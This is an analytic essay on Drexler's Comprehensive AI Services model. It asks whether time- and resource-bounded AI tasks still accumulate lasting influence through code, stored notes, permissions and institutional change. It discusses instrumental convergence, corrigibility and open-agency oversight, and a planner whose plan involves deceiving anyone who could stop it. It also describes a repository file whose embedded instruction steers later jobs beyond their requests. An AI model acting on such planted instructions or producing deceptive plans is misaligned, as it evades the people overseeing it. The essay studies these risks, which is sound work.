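# Lasting outputs of bounded AI services: does limiting each task limit the influence?

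## What a bounded AI service is and what it leaves behind

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how very capable AI could come into use as a large and growing collection of services, each doing a particular job for somebody, with no single goal-driven machine at the centre. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as an alternative to the usual picture of superintelligence as a rational agent that chooses its actions to bring about the future it values most. Drexler starts from the fact that AI developers already build systems that translate, recognise images or search the web, and are automating more and more of the building. If this goes far enough, the services come to cover nearly every task, including developing new services. General intelligence then belongs to the collection as a whole.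 Agents can still exist in this model, as one kind of product among others.

Much of the model's appeal is its safety. Drexler argues that a service with a limited job, limited resources and a deadline has no use for long-term power. But its output remains after the deadline. Code keeps running, documents stay in force, and later services build on both. Whether limiting each task also limits the combined effect of all the tasks on the world depends a good deal on what "limit" and "influence" mean.

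### Services, bounds and episodes

Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client", so an AI service is an AI system that performs tasks for a client. The client may be a person or another program, including a service that uses narrower services. A system with no client outside itself is not an AI service.

Drexler describes AI services as typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Each task has a definite result, and the system has a limited budget and limited time to produce it. These bounds do not cover what happens to the result afterwards.

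Translation is the standard example of a bounded AI service. The system receives a text and translates it, and the task is over. Drexler thinks that deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics or chemistry could make a translation system better, perhaps superhumanly good, without making the task any larger, because the system would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. He extends the point to building translation systems, which is also a bounded task. Its product is software that may translate for years, so the CAIS model includes bounded tasks whose whole purpose is to leave something lasting.

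An episode is one run of a service, from receiving a task to delivering the result. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses "episodic task" for any work organised around one bounded objective, even if it takes many hours of planning, testing and revision. Such a task is episodic because its objective is settled when the work is done.

A persistent artifact is anything an episode produces that remains and can affect people or later episodes, such as code, a document, a database entry, or a built system. A translated sentence is a persistent artifact if somebody puts it into a contract, but hardly one if a tourist reads it and closes the window. Drexler's model includes many persistent artifacts. In his sketch of AI-supported engineering, the design systems index new designs and cache them in a shared library so that later work can build on earlier results. Such a library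 is a shared store, a place where several episodes can read and write artifacts.

### An invented example: the city's billing software

Suppose a city bills its residents for water and waste collection, and maintains the billing software through 1,000 separate AI coding jobs of one hour each. Each job handles a request from someone at the city, such as adding a discount for pensioners, correcting a rounding error, or supporting a new bank's payment format. The job starts with no memory of earlier ones, reads the repository (the shared folder that holds the code and its history), makes one change, and ends. The next job starts from the updated repository. The 1,000 jobs total about six weeks of round-the-clock work, but the city may use the resulting software for decades.

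The example is invented, but the set-up is ordinary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the basic difficulty with long-running coding agents in a post quoted by VentureBeat: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project larger than the city's. Sixteen agents working in parallel wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three families of processor.

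Each new agent in that project began with no context in a fresh container, an isolated software environment. No agent directed the others, and Carlini had built no separate channel for messages between them, so they coordinated through the repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder and removed the file when it finished. Carlini's instructions also required progress notes, which gave the next session a place to start. Agents with no memory of earlier sessions can therefore produce a large and coherent piece of software, although this one had defects. Late in the project, new features and fixes frequently broke existing functions, and Carlini had to add stricter automatic tests to limit this.

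### Four things that can remain

The billing jobs can leave behind things of quite different sorts, and "persistence" is too coarse a word for them.

The simplest lasting output is a record for later runs. For example, one job adds a note to the repository that the rounding function should be left alone because the bank rejects the payment file if the function is changed. The note has an effect only when a person or a later job reads and follows it.

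Working code runs whether or not anyone reads it. The rounding function runs every night, and it would keep running even if every engineer in the city had forgotten about it.

A service can also leave behind a standing permission. Suppose job 40 needs to write to the payments table, so an engineer creates an access key for it. The job ends after an hour, but the key stays valid. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that keep information between tasks, lists as one of the basic hazards of such agents that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

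The service also leaves behind a changed institution. The software groups accounts by quarter, so the council moves the payment deadline to the end of the quarter, and the clerks, the call centre and the residents adjust. No file in the repository contains this change, and deleting the code would not reverse it.

In their review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly hold that a memory of past episodes, a task record from which work can resume, a learned skill and durable authority are not interchangeable. One practical reason to agree is that each calls for a different remedy. People can delete a bad record, but they have to replace bad code, and only someone with the right power can revoke a permission. Reversing a change to an institution may require a council vote. Ding and colleagues add that the danger of an error depends on what contains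 it. A wrong fact in an agent's memory is evidence that the model may weigh against other evidence, whereas a wrong stored skill is an action that the agent can carry out.

AI jobs much shorter than an hour have produced text that became law. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for a proposal to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The Independent reported that Rosário put the text before his 35 fellow council members unchanged, without mentioning where it came from. The South China Morning Post's *City officials in Brazil voted to pass bill that was secretly written* reports that ChatGPT took 15 seconds, all 36 members voted in favour, and the law came into effect on November 23.

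A national government has since planned something similar on purpose. ProPublica reported in January 2026, from agency records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation intended to write federal regulations with AI. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* reports that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Google's Gemini. It also reports that the department had already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule.

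In the Brazilian case, the page of text ChatGPT produced gained lasting force only because the council voted for it. The 15 seconds of drafting still mattered, since the council enacted ChatGPT's exact words. Even so, an episode's output often persists because an institution adopts it.

### A long task and a long-lived setting

Dou and colleagues distinguish long-horizon tasks from long-lived settings, and by their distinction the 1,000 billing jobs are not one 1,000-hour task split into parts. A long-horizon task is work on one objective over a long time, and it ends when that objective is resolved. A long-lived setting consists of the users, artifacts, constraints, decisions and procedures whose effects survive individual tasks. It spans many objectives and outlasts each of them. Two tasks belong to the same setting if one produces or changes conditions that can affect how the other goes.

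Carlini's compiler was mostly one long task split into pieces. Some agents had special assignments, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation, but all the work served one goal, a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, and test suites helped measure how far off it was. The city's billing software has no such goal and is never finished. The pensioners' discount and the new bank format come from different people who want different things, but the jobs share the repository and everything that has developed around it.

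A one-hour time limit meant to make an AI service safer can cut off a long task, but it has no comparable effect on a setting, which stays in place even when no job is running.

Dou and colleagues also describe bounded tasks that are meant to have lasting effects. Preparing one report is an ordinary episodic task, while correcting a preference that should govern all future reports is what they call a lifecycle task. The correction is also bounded, since it has a definite result and can be finished in minutes, but its purpose is to affect later work. Similarly, the city could request a one-hour job to write the coding rules that all later jobs on its billing software must follow. That job would stay within its limit even though the city had asked for a lasting effect.

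Ding and colleagues argue that the usual way of checking an agent fails once information survives from run to run and can shape or authorise later actions. If an agent resets after each task, its designer can examine one run at a time and conclude that the agent is behaving well if its instructions are clean and it used only the tools it had permission to use. But when information survives, job 600 may have a harmless request and proper permissions and still copy an error from job 30 into every bill. This is a point about checking, and it does not show that the AI doing any of the jobs has goals for the future. The argument also fits the billing jobs only loosely, because Ding and colleagues are writing about agents that keep an identity across sessions. They include a coding agent with a memory of its repository, but nothing in the billing example supplies such an identity, unless the repository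 does.

### Three meanings of "influence"

People who argue over whether a bounded service has long-term influence can mean at least three things by it. The first is reach, or how many people are affected and for how many years. The second is which outcomes the system optimises for. The third is which effects people can no longer undo.

Suppose job 212 changes the software so that it rounds every water charge up to the next cent. The change's reach is every bill sent to every household in the city for as long as the code runs. The job was optimised to satisfy a request and pass some tests, neither of which involved the city's revenue ten years later. In the first week, an engineer can undo the change by restoring one line. After five years, the annual accounts, a bank interface and a welfare office's calculations all rely on the rounded figures. These are the line's dependents, the later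 artifacts or institutions that would need rework if it changed. The line is still revisable if people can change or remove it with the time and money they can spare. It is inspectable if they can use tools to find out what it does within the same limits.

One of these meanings can easily apply without the others. A popular weather forecast reaches millions of people but is out of date by the next morning. A job that deletes the only copy of a small archive permanently affects a handful of historians. A system could persistently pursue goals in the distant future without achieving anything.

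Limiting how long an AI service works does not limit how far its effects reach. Fifteen seconds of work was enough to produce a city ordinance. More generally, Zhu and Cai treat how long an agent's objectives and memory last as one dimension and how directly its actions affect the world as another. A single short call to a bank's live software scores low on the first and high on the second. The top of the second scale is action in shared social and physical environments, where effects are hard to reverse.

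Drexler does not deny any of this. He writes that when a task has bounded objectives, its remote and long-term effects "will contribute no value and hence will be unintended, not actively optimized". That claim is about what the system selects for, and it allows such effects to occur. He says that even oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, inevitably affect the world through their clients' actions. He also accepts services working on broad, long-term problems. His position is therefore consistent with a one-hour job leaving code running for thirty years. An objection would have to show that the services, singly or together, come to select for long-term results, or that people lose the ability to undo the accumulated effects even though no service selects for that loss.

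Drexler argues that bounded services can stay safe because influence over the future doesn't help a system finish a one-hour job. A second position is that stored outputs give the services a memory, so many short runs can do what a single long-running agent would do. A third is that influence accumulates without any system aiming for it. The three positions differ on whether separate runs actually connect through what they leave behind, whether ending a task ends the incentive to shape what follows, whether people can still inspect what has accumulated, and whether they can still change it.

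## The case that bounded services stay safe

Drexler's safety argument answers a worry best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom held that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same few subgoals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Drexler discusses five of these convergent instrumental goals: continuing to exist, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. A powerful system that pursued all five could end up competing with people for control, whatever its makers had built it to do.

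Drexler accepts that this reasoning applies to some systems, but he thinks it applies to fewer than people suppose, and usually not to bounded services.

### Six premises

The argument runs through several sections of Drexler's report. He does not number its premises, but they come to about six.

1. From sections 19.1 and 19.4: convergent instrumental goals serve final goals that concern the future and have no fixed limit in scope or duration.
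2. From sections 8.6 and 19.6: practical tasks have such limits already, or people can easily set them. This includes the tasks of developing, monitoring and upgrading services.
3. From sections 6.6 and 19.2: any level of intelligence can go into a bounded task.
4. From section 19.4: in a bounded task, pursuing longer-term instrumental goals brings no net benefit and wastes resources.
5. From sections 8.3 to 8.5 and 11.6: optimising a system for a bounded task, with a cost on the resources it uses, tends to remove whatever the task does not need.
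6. From sections 6.7 and 6.8: a collection of such systems need not behave like one agent with one goal.

If all six hold, systems that have no use for long-term power can provide services at any level of capability, for nearly any practical purpose.

The claim about intelligence also comes from Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it to warn that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that it applies equally to modest goals, such as translating one sentence.

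A goal can sound modest and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noted that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a narrow subject, but "best possible" puts no limit on the time and material that may go into the game. The bounds that matter most are therefore those on time and resources. Correcting the city's rounding function within an hour on one rented machine is a bounded task, but making the billing software as reliable as possible is not, because that goal limits neither time nor resources.

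Drexler argues that for bounded tasks, stronger optimisation is closer to a safeguard than to the source of danger that people who worry about AI often take it to be. Fitting a machine closely to one job rules out others, which is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Abilities that a task does not call for cost something to build and run, so a development process that counts costs will leave them out. Drexler writes that components optimised like this will have no spare time to think about world domination. Developers can even set these costs above the real price of computing if they want a system with little spare capacity for planning.

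How much this rules out depends on how many resources the unwanted behaviour uses. Drexler writes that a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, but not ones that are "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". Irrelevant behaviour that uses few resources can survive. In the city's case, a tight resource budget doesn't prevent a service from leaving an access key valid after the job ends or putting a misleading comment in the code, because neither uses extra resources.

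Drexler proposes penalising side effects as well as the use of computing. According to section 8.4, optimisation under bounds alone does not aim at remote effects. If the objective also penalises unintended effects that matter to people, stronger optimisation actively reduces them. Penalising those effects requires predicting them, which is hard for code that may run for thirty years. Drexler suggests using models that predict human approval, trained on law, news, history and fiction. He grants that such models may miss unpredictable consequences, since predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event.

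Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two AI safety researchers who had talked with Drexler about the model, debated in 2019 whether power would be useless to a bounded service. Shah took the claim to mean that a bounded service will not pursue the standard instrumental subgoals unless they help before the deadline. Ngo asked what a service would do if it could seize far more resources for its task. He argued that if it left them alone, it would not really be maximising its objective, and if it took them, it sounded unsafe. Shah answered that it would take them, but said the hope was that it would have no way to seize and productively use large resources within the time limit.

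On Shah's reading, the premise depends partly on how much a capable system can acquire in an hour, so it becomes less reliable as systems get faster. Drexler answers that the objective should penalise resource use. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his January 2026 synthesis, describes this as minimising resource consumption where an open-ended agent would maximise it. That seems right if the objective includes that penalty, but a deadline alone does not add one.

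The sixth premise concerns the collection of services. Drexler argues that even if every service is a rational agent, there is no standard way to combine their goals into one. Services can compete for the same task, one can propose a plan and another criticise it, and a client can consult one and ignore its rival. He concludes that it would be strange to expect such a set to collapse "necessarily or naturally" into a single maximiser, which leaves open that some sets might.

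### Lasting outputs are part of the model

These premises allow a service's work to remain after the service stops, and Drexler designs for this. In the engineering service he sketches in section 26.4, a conversational layer turns a client's words, sketches and gestures into an informal concept, and a second layer turns the concept into technical specifications. The core of the system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. New designs go into the shared library. Those that pass screening and compare well with their competitors may go into use, and experience with them informs later designs.

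The library lets the output of one bounded task become the input of another. Suppose a service designs a pump controller in an afternoon, and the design enters the library with a bad assumption about water pressure. Fifty later services could copy that assumption while each did only its own job. Optimising for cost would not filter it out, because reusing a design costs less than making a new one, which is why the library exists.

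Services that build other services extend the chain. Drexler treats the system that builds a translator as the product of another bounded task, and the same applies to the system that performed that task. He describes the regress as "loopy, not infinite", because the services that develop services also come from service development. New products can keep appearing even though each run ends.

Drexler's safeguard is to separate development from use. A service does not rewrite itself while in use. A different process builds it for a purpose, and people can test the finished version extensively before anyone depends on it. This is an advantage over a system that changes as it works, because the version people test is the one they will use. But this testing covers one product at a time, and the pump controller might pass every test that its own developers thought of.

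Drexler does expect some trouble to come from the outputs of AI services. In Section 24.5, he calls for outside monitoring of AI research so that people can step in and "forestall misbehavior mediated by R&D outputs". He leaves open what that misbehaviour would look like and what monitoring it would require, and expects experience and safety research at the time to settle both.

### Tendencies without a will

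In Drexler's model, the five instrumental goals appear at the level of the whole system. People keep software that provides a valuable service without disrupting its own operation. Security services protect programs from tampering. Research services make AI more capable, and competition improves hardware and software. AI systems acquire resources by being useful to someone or, as Drexler notes, by theft and fraud. A world full of services would therefore tend towards self-preservation, better technology and the other goals, even if no system in it had planned for any of them.

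Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, a word that biologists use for a plant's growth towards light. They come from local incentives. He draws a comparison with the global economy, where firms and other bodies pursue all five goals today. Drexler allows that it may be useful to speak of what the economy "wants", but this does not make the economy an agent. He also rejects as circular the argument that a diffuse system would turn itself into a wilful agent to pursue these goals better. A system that could do this on purpose would presumably be an agent already.

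An agent that pursues resources may foresee an attempt to stop it and prepare. If a bad tendency comes only from incentives, people can change the incentives without a planner working against them. Companies that profit from the old incentives may well resist, though, and Drexler thinks it natural for the same goals to be "hotly pursued by human organizations" that employ AI services. The effects of such a tendency can also be large, just as a fishing industry can empty a sea without having a will of its own.

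### Where Drexler himself stops

Drexler accepts that bounded services may not stay bounded, and warns in section 14.8 that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He sees no bright line between agents and non-agents, or between rational planning and reactions shaped by blind evolution. Because humans evolved from much simpler cognitive systems, he concludes in section 6.9 that unintended agents in AI "must be a real concern". He proposes studying both how to design stable, transparent systems and what systems would look like if they had begun to act like agents.

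He still thinks the problem is more manageable than the classic one, because developers would routinely see odd interactions among services, study them, and learn which arrangements to avoid. In Section 11.7, he adds that systems built from stable, task-focused parts are easier to deal with than one self-modifying agent that might act as an adversary. This is plausible for failures that show up quickly, but it helps less with a defect that appears only after ten years and a change in accounting rules.

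A second reservation concerns speed. In section 24, Drexler responds to the fear that competition will push people out of AI research because they slow it down. He argues that basic research produces algorithms, training methods and other components, which need not affect the outside world directly. In his view, people can set its aims and watch its products without being in the research loop, so safety need not slow research. But section 24.7 excludes applications with direct effects on the world from this argument, and he says many of them will call for "iterative development with extensive human involvement". The city's billing software has such direct effects, so section 24 does not show that the city can have both fast changes and good oversight.

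Other reservations concern the clients. Section 25.7 says that a developer can optimise advice for how well it would work if the client accepted it, but that competing developers may still end up with systems whose advice appeals to people and harms them. Section 26.7 goes further, saying that effective human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems, because a system can give people what they think they want and still do damage. An artifact can then last for decades because everyone who approved it was pleased with it.

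### The reply to persistence

Drexler's best answer to the worry about lasting outputs is how he would organise the work around them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* models this on how human institutions handle large projects. Suppose the city wants to replace the part of its software that calculates water charges. Several AI planners propose competing designs. Other systems look for faults and lay out the trade-offs. A person at the city picks one proposal, or none. Specialised services then carry out the plan in pieces, each with its own authority and budget. Others monitor the results, and the plan includes a way to revise it.

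In this arrangement, an output starts as a proposal that people can reject and, if they accept it, becomes a product that they can monitor and replace. Drexler concludes that "the corrigibility problem doesn't arise when plans include plans for revising plans". A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The problem is that correcting a goal-driven agent may get in the way of its goal.

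In a February 2023 essay, Drexler had already called such an organisation an "open agency" and compared it with a single agent. A single agent may defend its goals against change, but a planning model takes its goal from a prompt, which people can rewrite if they want something else. A single agent may also hide its plans, whereas an open agency has to write them down so that other systems can carry them out. People then have good reason to reject a badly explained plan. The division of roles keeps the organisation steerable, so any role could go to an arbitrarily capable model.

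The reply also covers very ambitious plans. In *The Platform*, an article from the same series as the 2026 synthesis, Drexler considers plans that would span decades and mobilise vast resources. He calls generating even one of these "a bounded, episodic task", and expects people to examine and compare such plans and discard most of them, as they do with generated images. In the 2019 report, he wrote that people normally keep revising long-term strategies, so adopting one need not mean a long-term commitment.

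Drexler's forecasts also support the reply. He expects AI to speed up every stage of making things, from design to the adaptation of systems already in use, and to replace some processes end to end where people now patch the parts. He also expects more code to come with proofs that a machine can check. If he is right, replacing inherited software would get cheaper over time. A city that cannot afford to rewrite its billing software today might later do it in a weekend.

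The first gap in the reply is that a plan can include instrumental subgoals that its planner lacks. Shah argued at first that a bounded planner joined to a bounded executor would be generally capable without having such subgoals. He withdrew the claim after hearing the objection that a planner asked to cure cancer might return a plan that involves deceiving anyone who could stop it. He then said that the subgoals would be in the plan instead of the service. He thought this version of the problem was easier to handle but could not fully explain why. One reason might be that people can read a plan before they act on it. The exchange is important for lasting outputs because a plan is one. A service with no long-term goals can produce a plan for other services to gather resources for the next twenty years.

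Discarding also protects people only from the outputs they discard. The plan they adopt lasts, and its revision clause helps only to the extent that the city can use it. A plan can schedule a review for year five, but by then too much may depend on the old figures for the city to change them.

A perhaps more awkward problem is that the arrangement suits large decisions. Drexler says it emerges when "stakes and complexity make organization valuable", and the 2023 essay accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks. Most of the 1,000 billing jobs are about as small as fixing a rounding error, which wouldn't justify using three planners and a panel of critics. Much of what accumulates in the repository would therefore never have gone through the process that is supposed to make it safe.

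### A forecast and a recommendation

Whether services will look like this depends partly on which designs prevail. Ngo and Shah both found it plausible that AI services would do a great deal of skilled work before anyone built a single system that could do everything, but they doubted that the services would keep their advantage. Ngo objected that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Shah expected modular services to come first on any given task and integrated systems to replace them gradually, given enough data and computing power. He added that integrating the services more closely makes it harder to see what passes between them.

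Drexler thinks the advantage of a unified agent is mostly an illusion. An agent that can do everything must contain the same functions as a full set of services, plus something to coordinate them, and combining them in one opaque system does not make them simpler. This is a fair point about complexity, but it does not establish which design performs better, which is what buyers will care about.

In section 4, Drexler says that the model both describes how people build AI and prescribes that they keep building it that way. He calls it fortunate that the two agree, because people will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits the way development is already going. But he does not expect that trend to be enough. In section 12.10 he writes that many people want to build artificial general intelligence (here, a single agent with general abilities), and that it will probably arrive "unless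 actively prevented". In section 14.8 he mentions people who would build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money, and says that these agents pose particularly difficult problems. Ngo valued the model more as a research agenda than as a prediction.

The 2026 synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, grants that analyses of instrumental convergence are often correct given their conditions, but argues that those conditions are "contingent on design choices and task structures". If so, they also depend on people continuing to choose well. Someone has to set the limits, penalize side effects, provide critics and leave a person enough time to choose. Drexler answers that oversight is worth the effort because finding out what people want is part of designing anything for them. That may hold for a new water tariff, but it is less obviously true of the fortieth small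 fix in a busy month, when oversight mostly adds delay.

### What concerns the service and what concerns its outputs

The first five premises concern what a service would gain from power, how far its task extends, and what its developers select for. All five could be true of each of the 1,000 billing jobs even if the software they left behind became impossible to change. The sixth, that a collection of services need not be one agent, concerns the services' combined goals and also doesn't determine the state of the repository.

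Drexler bases his claims about outputs on his account of institutions, in which people examine proposals before adopting them, independent critics find the faults, monitors notice when something goes wrong, and people can revise or replace what they have adopted. Whether these things happen depends on money, attention and how many others rely on the output, and a deadline on the service doesn't guarantee any of them.

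The claim that remote effects contribute no value to a service belongs partly to both groups. It holds as long as the service's score depends only on the result of its own task. If the score, or the choice of which service gets the next job, depended on what earlier runs had left behind, the outputs would also affect the incentives.

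## The case that stored outputs give services a memory

Drexler's bounds apply to one run of a service at a time, but if each run reads what earlier runs wrote and adds to it, the series can do things no single run could, including carrying out a plan that takes months. A one-hour limit per job would then affect how the city divides the work on its billing software more than what the work accomplishes overall.

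The main parts of this objection come from two 2026 papers, neither of which is about Drexler's model. One is an engineering paper that describes an agent that keeps its long-term memory in files. The other is more theoretical and works out when something in the environment can replace memory inside an agent. Using their results to object to bounded services requires more than either paper establishes.

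### An agent whose memory is a folder

A language model acts on its context, which is the text it receives at each step. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, begin with the usual way of running a long task, in which the context contains everything that has happened so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ (such as an instruction or a search result), $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $c_t$ is the context. The context grows with every step until it no longer fits. The system then has to cut or summarise it, which can lose something the agent needs later.

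InfiAgent keeps the history in files instead. Three equations describe the arrangement:

$$S_t = \mathcal{F}_t$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{F}_t, a_t)$$

$$c_t^{\text{bounded}} = g(\mathcal{F}_t, a_{t-k:t-1})$$

In the first equation, the agent's persistent state $S_t$ is the set of files $\mathcal{F}_t$ in its workspace at step $t$, such as plans, data, code and half-finished results. In the second, the current files and action determine the next set of files. $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the action's effect on the files, which may be to create, alter or delete some. In the third, the function $g$ builds a new context at each step from the files and the last $k$ actions, written $a_{t-k:t-1}$. InfiAgent uses a $k$ of about 10.

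Yu and colleagues conclude that the context stays below a fixed size however long the task runs. This requires both a constant $k$ and a function $g$ that returns a selection of fixed size, because the folder can grow without limit. Whoever designs $g$ decides how much the agent sees of its own past.

A fifth equation covers long documents:

$$C_{\text{main}} \leftarrow C_{\text{main}} \cup \text{Tool}(\text{Query}, \text{Document})$$

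When InfiAgent's main agent needs a fact from a paper, it sends a question to a temporary, isolated model, which reads the paper and returns only the answer. The system then adds that answer to the main agent's context. The temporary model is a bounded service much like Drexler's translator, so InfiAgent does some of its long-running work through short-lived services.

### Three jobs and one plan

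Suppose the city wants to change the format of its customer numbers everywhere in the billing software, which is too much for a one-hour job. The same equations apply if $t$ counts jobs instead of steps, so that $\mathcal{F}_{501}$ is the repository when job 501 starts and $a_{501}$ is everything job 501 does to it. A new job has no recent actions of its own, so its context starts as the city's request and whatever $g$ selects from the repository.

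The city asks job 501 to begin the change. The job converts the customer table and adds a file listing two remaining stages, the invoices and the reminder letters. Job 502 reads that file, converts the invoices and marks the stage as done. Job 503 then starts from this repository:

$$\mathcal{F}_{503} = \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{F}_{501}, a_{501}), a_{502})$$

Job 503's input depends on what job 501 did, even though job 501 ended long before and job 503 has no memory. The same substitution works for any number of jobs, so a plan can last far longer than any of the jobs that carry it out.

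In this version the city asked for each stage. The objection becomes more worrying if it did not. Suppose the request for job 502 was only to correct the due date on invoices, but the file from job 501 included the line "any job that edits the invoices should also convert them". If job 502 followed that line, it would advance the plan even though its request had nothing to do with the plan. The equations allow this because the files can contain instructions as well as facts. But the equations have no term for a goal, or for how an agent chooses between its client's request and an instruction it finds in a file. They also leave out the city's engineers, who can edit the repository between jobs.

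### How much the files help

Yu and colleagues tested the arrangement on a long but simple job. They gave an agent a list of 80 academic papers and told it to read each one, summarise it and rate its relevance. They counted the papers whose summaries included at least one statement about the content beyond the title. For comparison, they ran a version that had no stored files and relied instead on a compressed history in the context.

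| Model | Average papers covered, with files | Average papers covered, without files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 | 3.2 |

With the files, the two stronger models covered all 80 papers in every run. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, stopped at 15 in its worst run. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less without the files. Still, the gap between runs with and without the files is large enough to support the claim that an agent with a small, constantly rebuilt context can continue a long job if it writes things down.

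The test mostly measures whether the agent keeps track of which papers it has done. The 80 papers are separate items, the list exists from the start, and the right next step is nearly always the next paper. A plan whose fortieth step depends on a judgement made at the fifth would be a harder test. InfiAgent did less well on DeepResearch, a benchmark that scores research reports on qualities such as insight and comprehensiveness. It scored 41.45 with the small model, while the best systems, which used much larger models, scored about 52. Yu and colleagues accept that files do not improve a model's reasoning and that a wrong conclusion, once saved, can spread to later steps.

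InfiAgent also works for one user on one task, with a top-level agent directing the others, whereas the billing jobs serve different people and no agent directs them. But developers already use much the same design to connect separate sessions. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for personal AI agents, describes the basic agent loop as stateless between tasks, so continuity has to come from an outside memory, part of which the system loads at the start of each task. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that last between sessions and that its model Claude can create, read, update and delete. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's engineers proposed having one agent set up the environment for a long project, and then having a coding agent make some progress in each session and leave artifacts for the next.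 Memory that links short runs is therefore an ordinary product feature, which companies offer because customers want long projects finished.

### When a trace can replace a memory

InfiAgent is an example of memory outside an agent. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) try to define such memory precisely in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

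They use the word "artifact" for an observation, where the billing example uses it for a file or a piece of code. An observation $o$ is an artifact of an earlier observation $o'$ if seeing $o$ now guarantees that the agent saw $o'$ before:

$$\mathbb{P}(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1, \quad t' < t$$

$O_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, and $t'$ is an earlier time. In the equation, the probability of the earlier observation given the present one is 1.

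Their example is a reader called Alice, who stops after a few pages and folds down a corner to mark her place. When she next opens the book and sees the folded corner, she can be certain that she had that page in front of her, unfolded, at some earlier time. The artifact is the sight of the folded corner, which saves her from having to remember the page number.

Martin and colleagues then prove what they call the Artifact Reduction Theorem. Let $H$ be a history of $m$ observations, together with the actions between them, that includes an artifact and the earlier observation it points to. Then there is a shorter history $H'$, with $m-1$ observations, for which

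$$\mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H) = \mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H')$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem therefore guarantees that the shorter history is exactly as good as the full one for predicting the agent's next observation.

The proof is short. Call the earlier observation $X$, remove it from the history, and call what remains $H'$. A standard rule of information theory splits the information in the full history into two parts:

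$$\mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H) = \mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; X \mid H') + \mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H')$$

The first term on the right is what the removed observation would add once $H'$ is known. $H'$ still contains the artifact, which determines the removed observation, so the term is zero. If a history contains several artifacts that point to different observations, repeating this step removes each observation in turn.

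The theorem depends on complete certainty. Its proof requires the artifact to establish what the agent saw at one particular earlier step, not only that it saw something at some time. Very little in a software repository is that reliable. A note reading "stage one complete" may be out of date or may have been wrong when it was written, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of error puts it outside the definition. Such a note can still be useful, but Martin and colleagues leave to later work the question of what partial information guarantees.

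### Learners on a grid

They also tested whether visible traces let a learner manage with less internal capacity. The learner had to find a hidden goal on a 13-by-13 grid. It saw a noisy black-and-white image of the area around it but could not see the walls. Each time it reached the goal, it received a reward of 1 and returned to the start. One version of the grid showed the shortest path to the goal on the floor, while the other showed only noise there.

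The simplest learners estimated the value of each possible move from a weighted sum of the pixels they saw, and their capacity was the number of weights per move. Averaged over 30 trials, a learner with 16 weights collected a total reward of about 6,467 when it could see the path and 184 when it could not. Without the path, a learner with 64 weights collected about 1,921, and the smallest size tested that matched 6,467 was 256 weights. Learners built on neural networks also tended to benefit from the path, though usually by less.

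The results are striking, but two features of the set-up limit what they show about memory. The 16-weight learner saw a patch of 4 by 4 pixels and the 64-weight learner a patch of 8 by 8, so capacity and the size of the visual input changed together. More importantly, the experimenters supplied the correct path, so the small learner was not recalling anything it had done. It was like a billing job that finds excellent instructions in the repository. Such instructions help a great deal, but somebody must already have known how to do the job.

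In a later experiment that is closer to the objection, the learner left a faint track that gradually faded. With 256 weights, the learner collected about 7,599 with its own track and 6,842 without one, and it also beat the 400-weight learner that had no track. With 64 weights, the figures were 2,029 and 1,921, a difference well within the margin of error. The learner's own track therefore helped at some sizes, but far less than a correct path from someone who knew where the goal was.

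Nothing in the reward encouraged the learner to leave a track or use it. Martin and colleagues call the resulting memory unintentional. This matters for bounded services because a trace can work as a memory even if nobody designed it as one.

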